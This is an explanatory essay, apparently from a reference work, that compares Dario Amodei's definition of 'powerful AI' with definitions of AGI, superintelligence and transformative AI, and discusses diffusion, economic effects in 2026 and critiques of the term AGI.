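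Hendrycks and colleagues use this theory to derive ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total, and divide the points within each domain. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for working out a hidden rule from feedback. A score of 100 percent means AGI. Many of the tasks, such as recalling the name of someone met the day before, are easy for people. The paper describes the tasks but does not supply a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, but two assessors may arrive at different scores.

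| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

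Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained. It made no progress in storing new memories. Like GPT-4, it got none of the four points for accurate recall, because it often made things up.

The total score is a poor guide to progress towards powerful AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues never meant it to measure. It adds up ten equal parts, so a model could reach 90 percent and still retain nothing its user told it yesterday. Each domain also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved famous open conjectures would gain no points for it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level" AI, and do not offer the score as a predictor of automation. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

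### Powerful AI compared with each definition

| | Level | Breadth | Learning | Body | Autonomy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Not mentioned | Unclear | Required | Not mentioned |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Must learn new skills | Not required | Separate scale | Not mentioned |
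| Chollet | Efficiency, not skill | New tasks of many kinds | The whole of the definition | Not required | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Hassabis, with the test of Burnell and colleagues | Median or 99th percentile of adults with secondary education | All human cognitive abilities | One of ten faculties, with memory as another | Not required, though movement is one possible output | Not a faculty | Not mentioned |
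| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Memory storage is one domain | Excluded | Not a domain | Not mentioned |
| Powerful AI | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields, or every remote task | In training or within a session | Not required, but must control tools | Tasks of up to weeks | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed |

Amodei requires a much higher level of ability than most of these definitions do. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers and ten living Nobel Prize winners. A thousand researchers are at or above the 99th percentile, so a system could be Exceptional in that field and still be well short of a laureate. The 99th percentile is lower still in the test Burnell and colleagues propose, because they compare the AI with ordinary adults, and a sample of a few thousand would probably contain no laureates.

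Powerful AI can require less breadth than AGI. If a model only has to excel in most relevant fields, it could qualify without being able to keep a beat or notice that a video shows something physically impossible. Either gap would lose it points on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. On the stricter reading, the model must beat the best humans at everything they can do through a computer, so it could not have such gaps.

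The definitions differ little on whether a system needs a body. OpenAI's covers paid work, much of which is physical, but Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant to require a body, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The definitions differ more on autonomy. A system that did every cognitive task brilliantly, but only one short step at a time and under supervision, could be AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition but would not meet OpenAI's or Amodei's.

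Only Amodei's definition includes the number of copies. The others define AGI as a property of one system, which might be so expensive that its owner can run only one copy. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed, but separately from the ten faculties, because speed depends partly on the hardware and the network.

### Four imagined systems

Two imagined systems show how the definitions differ. The "prodigy" is better than anyone alive at mathematics and programming but ordinary at everything else, and it forgets each session when it ends. The "average adult" does every mental task about as well as a typical person who has finished secondary school, and remembers and learns as that person would.

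The "slow genius" is better than the best specialist in every field and learns quickly, but it works at a tenth of human speed, and running one copy takes an entire computing cluster. The "fast experts" are a million copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can do nearly any existing office job for weeks without supervision. They have no lasting memory and cannot learn a new kind of job unless their developer retrains them.

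| | Prodigy | Average adult | Slow genius | Fast experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No: good at too few jobs | No: specialists do most jobs better | Unclear: excellent work, but very little of it | Yes, if physical jobs don't count |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No: strong in only two areas | No: Emerging, until it trains for particular skills | Yes, and Superhuman | No: can't learn new skills |
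| Chollet | Unclear: depends on how much practice it needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hassabis, with the test of Burnell and colleagues | No: memory below the median | Yes, at about the median | Yes | No: learning and memory below the median |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No: at most 90 percent | Nearly: may lose points in calculus | No: loses points for speed | No: at most 90 percent |
| Powerful AI | No: two of the five fields | No | No: one copy, and too slow | Yes, on the looser reading |

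A system can be AGI without being powerful AI, or vice versa. The average adult counts as AGI under Chollet's definition, and under Hassabis's if "humans" means typical ones, but falls far short of powerful AI. Running a million copies wouldn't change this, because a million average adults are not a country of geniuses. The fast experts qualify as powerful AI on the looser reading, but they meet only OpenAI's definition of AGI in the table.

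One could challenge the verdict on the fast experts because Amodei counts learning as part of intelligence, but they have both kinds of learning he accepts. The stricter reading is a bigger problem for them, because an unfamiliar job done on a computer is still a remote task, and a model that can't master it doesn't beat the best humans at all such tasks. Under the stricter reading, powerful AI would probably meet every definition of AGI in the table except perhaps Chollet's, which it could fail by needing far more practice than a person.

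The definitions also give conflicting results for real systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain test and Chollet's definition did not, and the economic definition gave no result because there was no evidence about whether AI had replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and calls for others to repeat it. The paper's explanation, that the definitions measure different quantities, is still persuasive. If it is right, more evidence about a system will not necessarily make the results agree.

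### Is powerful AI just AGI renamed?

Many people treat "powerful AI" as a new name for AGI. EDRM's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* (2024) described it as "quite similar to the AGI concept", and Redwood Research used "AGI" in the title of its article about Anthropic's forecast. Amodei has encouraged this. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he spoke of "AGI or powerful AI" or a country of geniuses as if the terms were interchangeable. When Patel mentioned people who think "we're basically at AGI", Amodei said he didn't believe it but did not object to the term.

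If "powerful AI" and "AGI" mean the same thing, the new term's only possible advantage is that it avoids the old one's associations. An article in Arena Magazine disputes that advantage, arguing that only the small AI community associates "AGI" with science fiction and hype, while almost everyone else will find Amodei's own definition very much like science fiction. This is a fair criticism of his reason for the new name, because a machine smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, running as millions of copies, is a startling idea under any name.

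The charge that "powerful AI" is just a new name for AGI is right about how people use the terms. In conversation, both mean the point at which AI could take over work that now needs human experts, and often nobody needs to be more precise. But their definitions differ. If Amodei had predicted "AGI" for 2026, readers could have taken him to mean something like the average adult, with no reason to think of millions of copies. Replacing "AGI" with "powerful AI" also loses something, above all the emphasis on learning. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary on his 2026 essay, notes that he does not mention robust generalisation, abstraction or world models (internal representations of how the world works), which is where someone who shares Chollet's idea of intelligence would start.

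OpenAI's charter has the AGI definition closest to Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Both definitions require autonomy and better-than-human performance, and neither tests how efficiently the system learns. But Amodei's is mainly about discovery and difficult intellectual work, while a system might meet OpenAI's by doing accounting, sales and customer service a little better than people, without making a scientific discovery.

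### Whether a model must learn on the job

The biggest difference in kind between powerful AI and most definitions of AGI concerns learning, which Amodei and Patel discussed for much of their interview. Amodei expected that training, together with learning within a session, would achieve at least "a large fraction" of a country of geniuses, possibly with gaps, even without lasting learning on the job. He described learning within a session as similar to a person's learning on the job, but a little weaker and more short-term.

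Patel put to Amodei an objection that he loosely attributed to the computer scientist Rich Sutton. According to the objection, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Amodei agreed that there was a "genuine puzzle", since models train on trillions of tokens and no human sees trillions of words, but he guessed that it didn't matter. He reasoned that people are born with abilities shaped by evolution, while a model starts as random numbers, so training has to supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn.

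Amodei also denied that developers need a practice environment for every skill. The aim is to give the model enough variety to generalise, which he had already seen happen with text. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of literary writing and did poorly on other kinds. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the internet. In Chollet's view, the amount of practice is what matters, so Amodei has conceded the main point. Amodei, however, defines powerful AI only by what the finished model can do.

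Coding is Amodei's best example, and he and Patel drew opposite lessons from it. When Patel argued that coding is special because the codebase serves as an external memory, Amodei replied that this supports his case, since a new engineer might take six months to understand a codebase and the model gets the same understanding by reading it. Patel admitted that he didn't know what to make of this, then cited a study of experienced developers who felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei answered that the gains within Anthropic were unambiguous. The study suggests that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Although it doesn't test learning, it is a reason to be careful with one piece of Amodei's evidence, that Anthropic's engineers seldom complain about the model's unfamiliarity with their code.

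For jobs without a codebase, Amodei's answer depends partly on how much a model can read at once. If reading a million tokens is worth one or two weeks on the job, six months would come to between 13 million and 26 million tokens, not counting video. Patel objected that the amount a model can read at once grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. He added that people find models less reliable on inputs much longer than that. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Models do badly with long inputs if they were trained on short ones, and serving long inputs takes a lot of chip memory.

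Developers could also let a model keep written notes between sessions. Notes would help with facts, such as a client's dislike of slow introductions, and might even count as part of the system's memory, since Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI together with its built-in tools. It is less clear whether notes can replace practice. Patel has tried using models to pick the best clips from a transcript, a text-only task, and he rates the results at about seven out of ten. He can't coach the model to an eight or nine, as he could a new employee. This is a better objection than the one about his video editors, because a model that struggles to edit video might just be bad at using a computer. If a model with months of notes and feedback got steadily better at choosing clips, that would be good evidence for Amodei's view.

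### The boundary with superintelligence

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in almost every domain that matters. Toner roughly defines it as AI that is "far smarter than humans in most or all ways". Both definitions require a wide margin over humans, whereas Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI sets no margin. A model that is slightly better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and worse than them in a few, can therefore be powerful AI without being superintelligent.

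Morris and colleagues set a lower threshold for superintelligence: a general system that outperforms all humans, even by a small margin. Whether powerful AI meets this threshold depends on which part of Amodei's definition is used, because the parts conflict. If each copy does every remote task with more skill than the most capable humans, it meets the threshold. If it only beats Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, it falls somewhere between Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. In January 2026, Amodei moved closer to the stronger claim when he described the geniuses as "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner.

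These comparisons concern a single copy, but the whole country of geniuses might count as superintelligent. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI and superintelligence, supports this view. Its "bare baseline" for superintelligence is many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. Amodei's country, at the top of his speed range, almost matches that minimum.

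Whether a million geniuses or a single greater intellect would achieve more probably depends on the problem. A million geniuses could search possible drug molecules faster than any human institution could. But if a problem needs an idea beyond any genius, all of them may fail, and the greater intellect might succeed. By Bostrom's definition, that intellect would be superintelligent if it were as far ahead in virtually every other domain. It would still not be powerful AI if its owner could run only one copy.

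Amodei's definition has no upper limit, so far more capable AI would still be powerful AI as long as it could run in large numbers. He expects powerful AI to help build even more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because extra intelligence helps less and less when something else is scarce. In particle physics, for example, researchers lack the data to choose between their theories. Amodei doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. If he is right, the step from powerful AI to superintelligence would matter less in fields like this one, where progress has to wait for experiments, but it could matter much more in mathematics, where progress may require only better ideas.

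## Powerful AI, transformative AI and the gap between capability and effect

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, whereas powerful AI, AGI and superintelligence are mostly defined by what a system can do. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how large a change it meant, since other people call much smaller changes "transformative".

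Because this definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for such a revolution. The second is to be able to do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people. The third is to be the technology that drives the revolution, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

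The test about jobs and wages concerns ability and price, so a system could pass it before anyone had put it to work. Karnofsky accepted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the broad one. Powerful AI could fail the jobs and wages test if the measure were the number of jobs, because it has no body and much of the world's work is manual. It would have a better chance if the measure were total wages, since office work tends to pay more. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often use something easier to measure, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth.

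The Alignment Forum's reference page *Transformative AI* says the term refers to AI's effects, whereas AGI and superintelligence refer to its capabilities. If so, transformative AI and powerful AI could each arrive without the other.

Suppose an AI system can only design materials. It can't hold a conversation, write software or prove a theorem, but its batteries and solar cells make electricity almost free, and within thirty years farming, transport and manufacturing have reorganised around cheap power. That system would be transformative AI but far from powerful AI. Karnofsky wanted "transformative AI" to include AI that beats people in only a few important domains, partly because this leaves more ways for transformative AI to arrive. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly criticises terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI for implying that people should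 be concerned mainly with human-like or general systems.

A company could train a model with all six of Amodei's properties but, fearing theft or misuse, never let it work outside a sealed test environment. The company would have powerful AI as soon as the model was trained, but life outside the company would not change. If the company instead sold the model freely and its customers needed twenty years to reorganise around it, powerful AI would become transformative long after it arrived.

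A developer could in principle test for powerful AI on the day training ends. A transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution takes much longer to recognise, and people may argue for decades about what caused it. This makes it hard to compare forecasts of powerful AI with forecasts of transformative AI. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, after long discussions with three technical advisers, including Amodei, who was then a relatively junior researcher.

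### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues at RAND divide the path from capability to effect into three stages. "Capability existence" is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" is when that ability is part of widely used products or working routines but has not yet had broad effects on society. "Societal transformation onset" is when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states at a significant scale.

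Amodei's forecast of powerful AI for 2026 is about when the capability will exist. Karnofsky's transformative AI comes well after AI starts to transform society, because economists could measure an effect on productivity long before it rivalled the industrial revolution. People who seem to disagree may therefore be talking about different stages. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who could both be right.

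The gaps between stages have varied widely. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. But these figures measure different things, since opening an account takes a minute and a company may need years to change how it works. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, could help deploy itself. For instance, it might rewrite the old software that prevents a bank from using it.

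Whether capability or effect matters more depends on the decision. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, so safety rules have to be based on what models can do. A government planning to retrain workers has more time, because it can watch what happens to employment.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects two extreme views of what would follow the arrival of powerful AI. The first is that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days. He replies that even a country of geniuses has to build hardware and wait for experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The second is that data or social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias with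 raising this concern, though he doubts they fully believe it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

Amodei looks for the truth between these extremes by borrowing an idea from economics. Economists ask how much extra output one more unit of labour, land or capital would bring if everything else stayed the same. For example, an air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains nothing by hiring an eleventh pilot. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a task, over what period, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He calls the added benefits the "marginal returns to intelligence" and guesses at five factors that limit them.

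The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and working with hardware and communicating with people also take time. The second is the need for data. When Amodei worked on measuring proteins, he had plenty of data, but it often didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell. More intelligence can't recover information that nobody measured, although it might lead to a better instrument.

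The third factor is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even enormous improvements in computing extend a forecast only slightly. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e stays within a tolerable error E for d × log₂(E/e) days. If errors double daily, each 1,000-fold reduction in the starting error adds only about ten days to the forecast.

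The fourth factor is constraints from humans, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as examples of technologies that worked but had much less effect because of regulation or misplaced fear. He says an AI with good values wouldn't want to break the law or harm people to get around these constraints. The last factor is physical law, which limits how fast anything can travel and how many transistors fit reliably on a chip.

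Amodei expects all of these limits except physical law to loosen with time, so that intelligence achieves relatively little at first and then increasingly gets around them. A country of geniuses would at first have to wait for animal experiments, but it might later learn the same things from cells in a dish. It could also help design better clinical trials. The framework lists what to measure in each field but doesn't include the measurements, so someone who thinks that human constraints take forty years to loosen can accept all five factors and still reject his timetable.

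### The "compressed 21st century"

Amodei applies the framework in most detail to biology, where he has worked. Many biologists doubt that AI can help much, because they think it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. He answers that his "virtual biologist" would do all of a biologist's work, including inventing new ways to take measurements.

His argument then depends on his view that roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are broad tools for measuring living things or intervening in them. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines, and optogenetics, a technique that makes a neuron fire by shining light on it. Such tools matter so much because they reduce the shortages of data and understanding that slow everything else.

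Next, he claims that more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people often make several of them, many could have come years earlier, and successful projects are often small and poorly funded. This is the most doubtful step. A scientist who has made one great discovery also finds it easier to get money and good students, which could explain some of the repeated success. And overlooked ideas such as CRISPR stand out only in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of many curiosities in bacteria, and a genius would have had to pick it out from others that led nowhere. The third reason is better evidence, since it suggests that a lack of money doesn't usually limit discovery.

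Amodei's argument also depends on most of the discoveries being independent. Even if they are, running ten times as many projects would take many more laboratories, animals and technicians unless the AI chose its experiments much better than people do. He expects it to choose better, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

The final step is from discovery to treatment. Clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but Amodei thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs rises roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug with one tenth of the effect takes about 100 times as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks a highly effective drug could get through the process in about a year, and that doctors and patients generally use new medicines once they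 exist.

He concludes from these premises that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". It would include reliably preventing and treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

The conclusion can hold even if only part of progress speeds up tenfold. Suppose major discoveries contribute half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its present rate. Progress would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years' worth, which is just within Amodei's range. If discoveries came only three times as often, ten years would bring 20 years' worth.

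He chooses ten times faster and not 100 because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Getting 100 years of progress in one year would require too many things to go right at the first attempt. Yet he says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which would be at least 100 times faster. The two statements are compatible because he expects a fixed delay, followed by much parallel work. If each discovery needs three year-long animal studies in a row, none is ready before the end of the third year, however many copies of the model are running. But a thousand teams could then finish at once, and the next round of projects could build on all their results.

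This delay also affects when anyone could check the prediction. If powerful AI had arrived at the end of 2026, Amodei's period would end between 2031 and 2036. Even then, some evidence would be missing, because researchers might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it, as he points out in a footnote.

Amodei is less confident about the economy, where human constraints and complexity matter more. He hopes perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is 20 percent annual economic growth, which would multiply output about sixfold in a decade, but he does not expect this to happen by default.

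### AI as "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that human and organisational change, only one of Amodei's five factors, sets the pace for the rest. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species whose abilities alone determine what happens next.

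Electrification is one of their main examples. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around production lines, which they had to learn to do by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and more slowly still in areas where mistakes can kill. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected.

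The sepsis tool was a weak system, and powerful AI might have noticed the error. But the hospital would still have had to find out whether it could trust the more powerful system, and failures like this one give hospitals good reason to test carefully. A more capable model can shorten the testing only if the people responsible accept the evidence it produces.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation based on it. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will limit its effects more than any lack of capability will. They chart views on two axes, how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles. They criticise people who defend existing institutions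 as an end in itself, as well as "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. As an example of determinism, they give the prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years, and they link to Amodei's essay.

The determinist label doesn't fit Amodei very well. Kapoor and colleagues say that determinists often ignore organisational, regulatory and social bottlenecks, but Amodei lists such bottlenecks and builds his estimate around them. The two sides are also fairly close on drug trials. Kapoor and colleagues think analysts should start by identifying trials as the bottleneck and then work out how to speed up testing, perhaps with computer simulations. Amodei proposes much the same. They disagree about who will remove the obstacles and how quickly. Amodei expects the AI itself to do much of this work within a few years, while Kapoor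 and colleagues expect it to require difficult institutional reforms.

### Is diffusion an excuse?

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei also described "one fast exponential" in what models can do, and another, following behind it, in their spread through the economy. He said this spread would be much faster than that of any previous technology, but not instant.

Amodei's example of delay was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can start using it almost at once, but at a large company, lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to set it up for every employee. A large company that sells food adopts the same product many months after a start-up does. Even so, Amodei said that big banks and drug companies were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

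Patel's objection was the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's. He suggested that "diffusion" is an excuse people make when a model can't do the job. Companies hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky. An AI should be easier to take on, he said, because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes, share what it learns with its other copies, and come already vetted. Yet people earn more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Amodei replied that the delays are real and don't come only from the limits of the models.

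Patel's argument is strong when applied to powerful AI, because Amodei's definition requires the abilities of a smart remote employee. If a company has such a system and still can't find a use for it in a year, either the system isn't as good as an employee or something specific prevents the company from using it. Medicine and law have such barriers, including licences and rules about liability for mistakes. Many office jobs have fewer, so adoption there would be a better test of whether a model is good enough.

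Amodei's main evidence for fast diffusion was Anthropic's revenue, which he said had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. That is very fast for one company, but $10 billion is only about 0.03 percent of the American economy. Three more years of tenfold growth would bring Anthropic's revenue to $10 trillion, and Amodei agreed that the curve couldn't go on forever. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and some may still be finding out whether it is worth the money.

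### Economic effects in 2026

In RAND's scheme, effects on the economy follow capability and deployment, but so far the clearest effects have come from companies preparing for AI that doesn't exist yet. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects about $10.3 trillion of American investment in data centres and their equipment between 2025 and 2032. At an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, this would be larger relative to the economy than the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms. Five of the largest technology companies were on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time exceeded the cash their businesses generated.

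*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates how much this spending has changed the economy. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare what happened with what would have happened if data centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra spending had reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of the difference is due to imports, which Furman assumes made up 75 percent of the extra spending. When a company buys a foreign-made server, statisticians add the price to investment and then subtract it as an import, because GDP includes only what a country produces itself.

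| Furman's simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre spending alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centre spending and the stock market boom, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centre spending alone, end of 2028, if it levels off at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centre spending alone, end of 2028, if it grows by a further 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

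The stock market matters because people whose shares have risen spend more. None of these figures includes any work done by AI, so they would be the same if the data centres stood idle, as long as companies kept building them and investors stayed confident. Furman leaves out productivity gains, meaning more output per hour of work, because he considers the signs of them "debatable and not large". He also warns that his results come from a single model.

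Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary by survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, based on Census Bureau data. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries at about the same time, in which 69 percent of businesses reported using it. The surveys covered different firms and may have counted different things as use, since a company where one accountant sometimes asks a chatbot a question could reasonably answer either way.

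Depth of use probably matters more. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that pattern holds, counting lost jobs would miss much of AI's effect.

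Results for single tasks don't carry over easily to whole firms. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. If a firm can't tell the two kinds of task apart, the losses may cancel out the gains. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate in June that gains on individual tasks do not automatically become measurable gains in productivity or wages, because firms also have to invest in the changes that make AI useful. Economists call one version of this the "productivity J-curve", in which a major new technology shows little benefit in the statistics during a long period of reorganisation.

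A J-curve is difficult to test early, because a technology that will pay off later can look the same for years as one that never will. Data from 2026 cannot show how fast powerful AI would spread, because they come from firms using weaker systems. The data do fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how organisations have responded so far, but they are not evidence against Amodei's date, which is a forecast of when a capability will exist.

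Economists at the Federal Reserve expect AI to have large effects but have found only small ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on the labour market are small and mixed, with some evidence that it affects people early in their careers. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the rise began too early for generative AI to have caused it. But in March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, his regularly updated review of the evidence, that after a large upward revision the national productivity figures were beginning to show gains from AI. Both views may be partly right, because AI could have added to a rise that other causes began. If Imas is right, productivity should rise fastest in the industries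 that use AI most intensively.

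## The dispute over whether such terms are useful

Critics object to the term "AGI" for several reasons besides its many definitions. Some think it is no longer useful. Others think it gives researchers a bad goal, or that it refers to something that doesn't exist. They were mostly writing about AGI, but several of their objections also apply to "powerful AI".

### Why the vagueness matters more now

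Toner doesn't object to vague terms as such. Love, justice and freedom are vague, but people still understand roughly what a speaker means by them. She thinks "AGI" worked the same way in the early 2000s, when one AI system could recognise zip codes and another could filter spam. Anything people called AGI was so far beyond these systems that the differences between definitions hardly mattered.

AI abilities have turned out to be "jagged", above experts at some tasks and below ordinary people at others. Toner expects this to leave big gaps between the times when AI meets different definitions. Those times would have been close together if machines had improved evenly, perhaps from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, as once seemed possible. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because the first version of ChatGPT was below human level in most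 ways but was clearly general in a way earlier systems were not.

Toner writes that by early 2026, serious people had claimed on several occasions that AGI already existed, while others thought it was at least a decade away. According to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Without a definition of the term, readers can infer little from his remark about what the company's new model could do. Toner imagines three people using the word in one conversation. The first means a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, the second an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain.

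"Powerful AI" will have the same problem when a system has some of Amodei's six properties and lacks others. People could at least say which property was missing. But they would still disagree about whether a model qualifies if it beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields and is worse than the best humans at some remote tasks, because Amodei's definition supports both answers.

### Toner's milestones

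Toner finds that people use "AGI" mainly for two purposes. The first is to say that AI still has a lot of room to improve. For this she suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or "superintelligence", which is also vague but still distant. The second is to predict that life will change abruptly once AI reaches some point. She advises people who predict this to name the point and explain why it would matter, and she gives four examples. The last column of the table compares them with Amodei's definition.

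| Milestone | Why it would matter, according to Toner | Would powerful AI reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | Could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster | Probably, if Redwood Research has interpreted the definition correctly |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Could cause massive, permanent job loss | Not necessarily: on the looser reading, it might be unable to learn a new kind of job |
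| Self-sufficient AI | Could do without humans altogether | Not necessarily: it might depend on people for electricity and chips |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | Should radically change how people treat it | Unknown: the definition leaves consciousness out |

Self-sufficient AI, an idea associated with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, would not need humans for energy, chips or anything else. It would have to mine and refine metals, run chip factories, maintain power stations, and build the robots to do this work. This standard is physically much harder to meet than Amodei's, but it doesn't require the AI to write good novels, or perhaps even to be as clever as a Nobel Prize winner. It may be the more important threshold for someone worried about human extinction, because an AI that depends on people to keep its power on would not survive without them. Powerful AI could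 still bring that threshold closer by designing better robots.

It can also be unclear whether a milestone has been reached. If AI does all of a company's research but a human still approves the computing budget, people will disagree about whether the research is fully automated. The milestones are still easier to argue about than AGI, because each comes with a predicted consequence. For example, someone who expects automated research to cause an intelligence explosion can check whether progress speeds up.

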